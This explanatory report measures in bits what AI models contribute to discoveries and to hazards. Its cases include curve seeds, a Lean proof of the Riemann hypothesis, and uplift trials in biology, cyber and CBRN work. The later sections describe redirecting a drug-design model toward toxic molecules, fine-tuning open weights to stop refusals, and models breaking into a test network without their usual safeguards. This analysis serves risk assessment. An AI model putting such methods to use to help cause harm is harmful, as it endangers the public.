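The following division of the credit into bits is this report's own estimate, since neither Anthropic nor Valsorda has made one. Suppose an expert who had set the joke aside could think of about 1,000 equally plausible origins for the seeds, such as physical noise, the digits of a constant, or one of many generators started in one of many ways. Picking the right one then takes 10 bits. This is the weakest of the three numbers, and 5 or 15 bits would also be defensible. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, so finding the starting time takes 26 bits. Finding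 the seed among the first 2,048 candidates takes 11.

| What somebody had to find | Estimated bits |
|---|---|
| The kind of origin | 10 |
| The starting time | 26 |
| The candidate's position | 11 |
| Total | 47 |

The hypothesis accounts for about a fifth of the bits and the remaining search for about four fifths, but finding the hypothesis was the harder part. With the right hypothesis, an ordinary computer can easily check the remaining 137 billion or so candidates, and the algebra made even that search unnecessary. People without the hypothesis spent years trying phrases. They had the same published seeds and an equally exact way to check their guesses, so the checking method doesn't explain why Claude succeeded and they failed.

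The answer is also very unlikely to be a coincidence. A seed has 160 bits and the explanation uses about 47 of them, which leaves 113 bits of agreement. A wrong explanation of this size would match by chance about once in 10^34 tries.

Most of the 10 bits seem to have come from the model, though the employee may have helped by leaving out the joke. Solinas's recollection had made people less likely than a blind guesser to try the right explanation, so a prompt that repeated it could have contributed a negative number of bits. The count also depends on the baseline. A programmer from the 1990s who had never heard the joke might have tried the C library almost at once, and compared with that person, Claude supplied perhaps two or three bits. The published seed already contained the starting time and the position, so for those Claude contributed a fast method of extraction.

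Valsorda uses the same kind of count to assess the suspicion that the NSA planted a weak curve. Even if the agency could pick any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it had barely 30 bits of choice. One proposed way to plant a weak curve needed 70 bits. It is still a small puzzle why the program skipped some candidates that would have worked, including the 876th in the P-256 run.

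### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. The proof was written as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had himself and Claude work on a combination of two ideas that had already succeeded in a much simpler setting, and he guided them to the right setting for the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

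Alpöge's main example involves the theta lift, a construction that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. The proof applies theta lifts in a chain, and Claude suggested that for a sum over numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, or 1,000 links for numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected this line to astonish other mathematicians. He also credits outside help in his timeline, which begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on October 6, about six weeks before the timeline ends.

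According to this account, Alpöge supplied much of the direction and Claude much of the technical invention, including at least one surprising idea. But the account is one participant's recollection, and no experiment compares the result with what Claude would have done alone or with a less expert partner.

The Lean checker adds certainty, which doesn't depend on trusting either of them. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for accepting the proof:

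- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption.

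The checker alone can't explain how the proof was found. If a billion computers had each accepted or rejected a billion proofs per second since the Big Bang, they could have supplied at most about 118 bits. The proof needs far more, though its original length overstates how much. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides an exported copy that takes up 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 when compressed. On November 25, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

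If each of those 76,000 lines required just one yes/no decision, a blind search through whole proofs would face 2^76,000 possibilities, and the checker's 118 bits would cover less than 0.2% of the decisions. The rest had to come from the model, Alpöge and the mathematics both had learned. As with any proof, their contribution is better measured by the search time it saved than by its description length.

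A checker can contribute much more when it checks a proof piece by piece. If it rejects one of two attempts at each line, it can supply one bit of information per line, which keeps the total number of attempts manageable. But this only ensures that each step is valid. Lean accepts true statements that don't advance the proof, so somebody still has to decide which intermediate results are worth proving. In this case, those decisions included the theta lifts and the length of the chain.

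Checking the proof also doesn't make anyone understand it. Alpöge released it before he had mastered all the mathematics around it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The guide's second version is 265 pages long and reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves in full. Mathematicians could therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, on excellent evidence, before they could explain why.

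### The Erdős problems that were already solved

Checking a proof also doesn't show whether it is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician whose website had listed the ten as open, objected that "open" meant only that he himself knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers, and Weil deleted the announcement.

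Finding those papers was useful, since an expert who maintained the list had missed them. But the information in the solutions came from the papers, and GPT-5 supplied only the much smaller amount needed to locate them and recognize what they proved. It should be compared with a person who had a good library and plenty of time, and who would eventually have found the same solutions. The episode is evidence about GPT-5's ability to search the literature, but almost no evidence that it can invent mathematics. Lean would not have caught the mistake of treating old solutions as new, because it accepts a formal copy of any valid proof, whether old or new.

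Retrieval cannot explain the Riemann proof in the same way, because the literature contained no proof to retrieve. Claude and Alpöge's proof does use a lot of published mathematics, as nearly every new proof does.

### Unpublished failures

Case reports can show that something is possible, but they seldom show how often it works. Suppose a company tries its model on 1,000 open problems, and the model has a 0.2 percent chance of solving each one. The company can expect two successes, and if it publishes only those, the model looks far more capable than it is. The published proofs are still correct, but readers would need to know about the 998 failures to estimate the model's chance of solving the next problem.

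FunSearch's developers were unusually open in reporting that only 4 of 140 runs found the cap set with 512 points. Choosing a successful run therefore supplied about 5 bits of information, in addition to what selection within the run supplied.

Some reports give the cost of a successful search. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a new attack on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, finding each attack cost about $100,000, and the HAWK result took 60 hours. A complete search budget would also include any algorithms on which the model found nothing.

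The Next Web understates the human part in the same work by describing both discoveries as mostly autonomous. In the published prompts, researchers repeatedly told the model to keep going, to stop switching targets and to look for something worth publishing. These instructions contain very little information, and none about the attacks themselves, but without them the model might have given up, making its probability of success close to zero.

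### Testing the choice of experiments

A controlled test avoids some of these problems by holding every part of the process constant except one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) does this for the choice of experiments in AI research. A model or a human expert designs the experiments and draws conclusions from them, but the same coding agent always runs them, so programming skill can't explain a difference between two participants.

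The test has eight open-ended research tasks, which 24 recruited experts also attempted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. In terms of search time, that saves about 1.2 bits compared with a strong baseline. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, or eightfold in nine months.

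The 1.2-bit advantage is much smaller than the 10 bits estimated for the curve seeds, but it is better evidence of a general ability because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the tasks in advance and measured people on the same ones. The seeds became a case report because Claude had solved them. In *TasteVal*, people still decided which eight questions were worth asking.

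## Hazard assessments: model tests, design studies and trials with people

A program that generates candidates and keeps the best ones can find harmful things as easily as useful ones. Fabio Urbina and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a generative model for designing drugs. The system normally penalized molecules that a second program predicted to be toxic, and the researchers made it reward them instead. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), this approach yields 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review, notes that these included known chemical weapons and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the predictions about the new ones may be wrong.

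### Which part held the dangerous information

Reversing the score added one bit of information, which was whether to select for high or low toxicity. The generator proposed chemically plausible molecules, which is as useful for finding a medicine as for finding a poison. Most of the information about toxicity was in the predictor, because only the predictor could distinguish toxic molecules from harmless ones.

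If the predictor gave random scores, the output would be an ordinary list of plausible molecules. Replacing the generator with an enumerator would slow the search, but the predictor could still flag molecules as toxic.

*ChEMBL-Likeness Score and Database GDBChEMBL* (Bühlmann and Reymond, 2020) describes GDB-17, a catalogue of 166.4 billion molecules with up to 17 atoms, not counting hydrogen. A program enumerated them using simple rules about which structures are stable and possible to make. The list almost certainly includes many poisons, but nobody says that the catalogue knows about poisons. It provides none of the about 37 bits of information needed to pick out one molecule.

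Most of the molecules in GDB-17 are too complex for chemists to make. Bühlmann and Reymond therefore selected 10 million whose parts often occur in molecules with known biological effects. That selection supplied about 14 bits of information, and choosing one molecule from the smaller list takes another 23. Simple rules also don't guarantee that a molecule can exist. *Complete Computational Exploration of Eight-Carbon Hydrocarbon Chemical Space* calls GDB-17 the largest enumeration so far, but found that some molecules in an earlier catalogue from the same series were unstable.

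A neural network can do the same job as an enumerator. In a paper on a larger catalogue called GDB-20, Buehler, Javor and Reymond (2026) used generative models to sample 12 billion molecules from a set of about 32 trillion, then ran separate filters for toxicity and drug-like properties. How a list is generated matters less for safety than whether something can pick out its dangerous entries.

The danger of such a list also depends on the predictor's errors. Suppose one molecule in 10,000 is truly dangerous, and a predictor flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Then only about one in 112 flagged molecules is dangerous. The predictor has provided 6.5 bits of information, and someone still has to obtain nearly 7 more by testing. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* similarly concludes that the 2022 study showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design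 system, but did not show that the resulting molecules were toxic.

### Designing a virus that infects bacteria

In 2025 researchers went further and tested a model's designs in a laboratory. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues designed bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, using a well-studied natural one as a template. According to *AI Generates Viral Genomes*, the models generated 11,000 candidate genomes, computer filters kept 302, and the researchers synthesized 285. King and colleagues found that 16 of these were viable.

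That is 5.6 percent of the genomes they synthesized. The computer filters kept one candidate in 36, which amounts to about 5.2 bits of selection, and the laboratory tests added another 4.2 bits. This much selection could not have found a working genome among random DNA sequences. The template's genome is about 5,400 letters long, with four possible letters at each position, so about 2^10,800 sequences of that length are possible. McCarty points out in *AI-Designed Phages* that even the simplest genome contains several genes, which makes it harder to design than a single protein. If a genome had ten parts, each with an independent 75 percent chance of working, all ten would work together only 5.6 percent of the time.

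Random DNA is too weak a baseline, however, because the researchers used a working virus as their template. Copies of that template with random changes would be a better baseline. If each change independently had a one in five chance of destroying the virus, a copy with 10 changes would work 11 percent of the time, which is better than the model's designs. A copy with 100 changes would work about once in 5 billion tries, and relative to that baseline, the model and its filters would supply about 28 bits of information. The success rate is therefore impressive only if the designs differ considerably from the template. A fair comparison would make the same number of random changes, apply the same computer filters and test the results in the same way.

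### A trial in a laboratory

A design study shows what experts can do with a model. To find out whether a model helps people without expertise, researchers measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with the model than similar people achieve with other sources, usually the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, held in the summer of 2025. The trial included 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Half of them, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other half had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave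 them goals but no instructions, and the judges did not know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Taken literally, these rates mean the models supplied −0.3 bits.

Nine successes are too few for a firm conclusion. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. Because the real rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. That is about half a bit, or 1.4 bits at the top of the range.

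The models seemed to help people get started. Participants who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. But their belief that the models were helping fell during the trial, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

These results contrast with the models' test scores. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. One common explanation for the gap is that people cannot easily get tacit knowledge, the practical skill acquired by doing laboratory work, from text.

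Wrong advice was also part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, which requires only a computer. Of the people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several pieces, of which only some were right. Like pass@k, this scoring gives credit for a right answer even if it comes with wrong ones, so a person who requested all 17 pieces would have passed.

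According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of them also used a suitable method. Of those 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. The 29 may have been better at laboratory work than the others, so correct advice might not have brought everyone to that rate. Still, the models' mistakes held back many people before their manual skill mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift.

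*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that inexperience is a weak safeguard, because the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial neither proves nor refutes this. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, yet more than 90 percent of both groups failed to complete the core tasks.

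### Trials at a computer

Novices gained more from models when they could do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and design problems from eight biology benchmarks. Ten alternated between working with and without models, and the researchers randomly assigned the other 47 to one condition.

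Models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is a ratio of about 3.4, or 1.8 bits. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the figure, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The review is probably right that models help more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, although the two trials used different tasks and measures of success.

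One result shows how much uplift depends on the baseline. In one virology task, all participants received a published paper describing the central method. Those who also had models scored 53.4 percent and those without scored 58.2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper had already supplied most of what a model could add. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this explanation less certain, but the result fits the idea that the right document can replace a model.

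The novices also filtered the models' answers badly. On a molecular biology test, novices with access to models scored 25.3 percent, compared with 49.2 percent for a model working alone. A person who rejects correct answers supplies a negative number of bits, here about −1 because the score fell by about half.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which Amazon researchers and outside specialists ran on a model before its release. 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used the model from the start, another used only public tools such as a search engine, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the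 model.

The researchers called uplift material only if the model significantly improved a score for both new and revised plans, by at least 10 percent of the scale each time. Only the radiological plans met this test. But in all four fields, including the three without material uplift, experts rated the instructions expert-level in a substantial share of the plans written with the model, from 19 percent in biology to 69 percent in chemistry.

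These scores depend on the experts' judgment, because nobody carried out a plan. The 10 percent rule can also miss changes that matter. If the estimated chance that an attack succeeds rises from 1 to 4 percent, it quadruples but increases by only 3 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues partly address this with a separate criterion that compares the estimated chances with the record of past attacks.

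*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Most estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. For novices, the models helped most with the first questions, perhaps because early progress motivated them to continue.

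That trial used models such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that these two newer models broke into a well-defended test network in every completed run. They worked without human help or their usual cyber safeguards, and AISI had not planted a route for them to find. Trials that measure how well a novice uses a model can badly underestimate what the model can do alone.

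### How developers use the results

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon tie the release of a model to risk thresholds in their safety frameworks. According to Gupta and colleagues, the questions in such frameworks are generally whether a model gives non-experts expert-level instruction, whether it would let them reliably produce and use a weapon, and whether it helps them materially more than public tools do. A trial is one way to answer these questions.

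When Amazon's model exceeded the threshold for radiological weapons, the company changed its training data and content filters and repeated the tests. The changed model stayed below the thresholds. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar use of results at Anthropic, where trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. That finding contributed to the company's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3.

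Small trials are better at detecting a large effect than at ruling one out. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier uplift trials had only 8 to 10 participants. Even with 20, a trial can easily miss a real effect. Suppose ten people use a model, ten others use only the internet, and nobody in the second group succeeds. The difference would be significant on a standard two-sided test only if at least five people in the first group succeeded.

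The same problem affects the much larger laboratory trial. If a developer had set its threshold at a doubling of the success rate, the result would have been compatible with a model either well below the threshold or above it. To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer needs a trial result whose whole plausible range lies below it.

Developers also need to consider the absolute success rate. A rise from 1 in a million to 4 in a million and a rise from 20 to 80 percent are both gains of 2 bits, but among 1,000 people who try, the first adds almost no successes and the second adds 600.

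### Releasing the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, so testing the model as released is not enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure of task complexity, the length of the shortest program that performs a task well enough. The hazard would be the number of bits by which the weights shorten that program for a harmful task. The researchers reason that the release does not make the task easier if the weights hardly shorten the program.

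The proposal is not yet a practical test, because nobody can reliably estimate the program's length without the model. The result also depends on the baseline. The new weights may shorten the program by a million bits compared with having no model, but by none compared with a model that people can already download. To measure the added hazard, the programs with and without the new weights should both have access to everything already public.

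Like Kolmogorov complexity, this measure ignores computing time. Weights that hardly shorten the program might still cut the search for a harmful design from a century to an hour, so an assessment should also measure the search time they save.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous information out of the weights from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering text about dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, out of the pretraining data. The resulting models kept their general abilities but did badly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They resisted attempts to restore this knowledge with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning.

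At about 3 bits per token, that much text holds roughly 900 million bits, over four million times as many as the 26-byte update that improved a model's mathematics. If the dangerous knowledge had still been in the weights, that much fine-tuning would probably have brought it out. By contrast, when Deeb and Roger tried to remove facts after pretraining, retraining on unrelated facts restored most of the lost accuracy.

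Even after the training data is filtered, a user can put a scientific paper in the prompt, and a capable model may be able to work out some missing facts. A model without the relevant knowledge can also propose many designs for someone else to test.

### The cost of checking

Suppose a model gives a novice 1,000 plausible plans, only one of which would work. If only an expert can recognize that plan, the novice still lacks the information needed to pick it out, about 10 bits, and an expert who could supply it might not have needed the model. On this argument, output that only an expert can recognize as correct adds little danger. The laboratory trial partly supports this, because participants often acted on wrong advice without noticing it was wrong.

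The argument fails when a novice can easily find out whether a plan works. A program that knows nothing about a six-digit code will open a lock in at most a million tries if nothing limits the number of attempts. It needs no expert to identify the right code, because the lock opens when that code is entered. The average search time is the time needed to produce and check one candidate, divided by the success rate. A model can reduce this time by raising the success rate, but a faster check also reduces it, even if the model doesn't improve. The next table shows the most information that a year of testing can provide.

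| Time per test | Tests in a year, one at a time | Most bits supplied | With 1,000 tests at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 31.5 million | 24.9 | 34.9 |
| One hour | 8,760 | 13.1 | 23.1 |
| One week | 52 | 5.7 | 15.7 |

Suppose a harmful task requires 40 bits of information beyond what blind chance supplies. An attacker who can run 1,000 one-second tests at a time needs about 5 of those bits from a model. If each test takes a week instead, the attacker needs about 24 bits from the model.

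Software is often close to the first case. An attacker can run a program in a private copy of the target system and see at once whether it works, and error messages often reveal which step failed. If an attack has five steps and each guess at a step succeeds once in 100 tries, guessing all five together takes 10 billion attempts on average, while checking each step separately takes about 500. AISI's test network also lets a model try something, observe the result and try again. The models tested there probably knew a lot about computer security too, so we can't tell from their success rate alone how much of their success came from trial and error.

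In biology, tests usually take days or weeks and require materials, equipment and skill. The bacteriophage researchers could screen 11,000 genomes by computer but synthesized only 285. The novices in the laboratory trial had no limit on attempts, but eight weeks didn't leave time for many. Slow testing therefore gives some protection against a model with little knowledge of biology. MIT Technology Review reports that many scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

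That protection will weaken if testing becomes cheaper. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents already let experts test and refine far more designs on a computer, and that automated laboratories may eventually let models learn directly from experiments. Computer predictions can already replace some experiments, though errors in the predictions limit how much information they provide.

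A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge shows that a model supplies few bits of information on its own, but the model may still be unsafe because an attacker may be able to get the rest by searching. A hazard assessment should therefore also state which tests an attacker could run, how reliable and expensive they are, and how many the attacker could afford.
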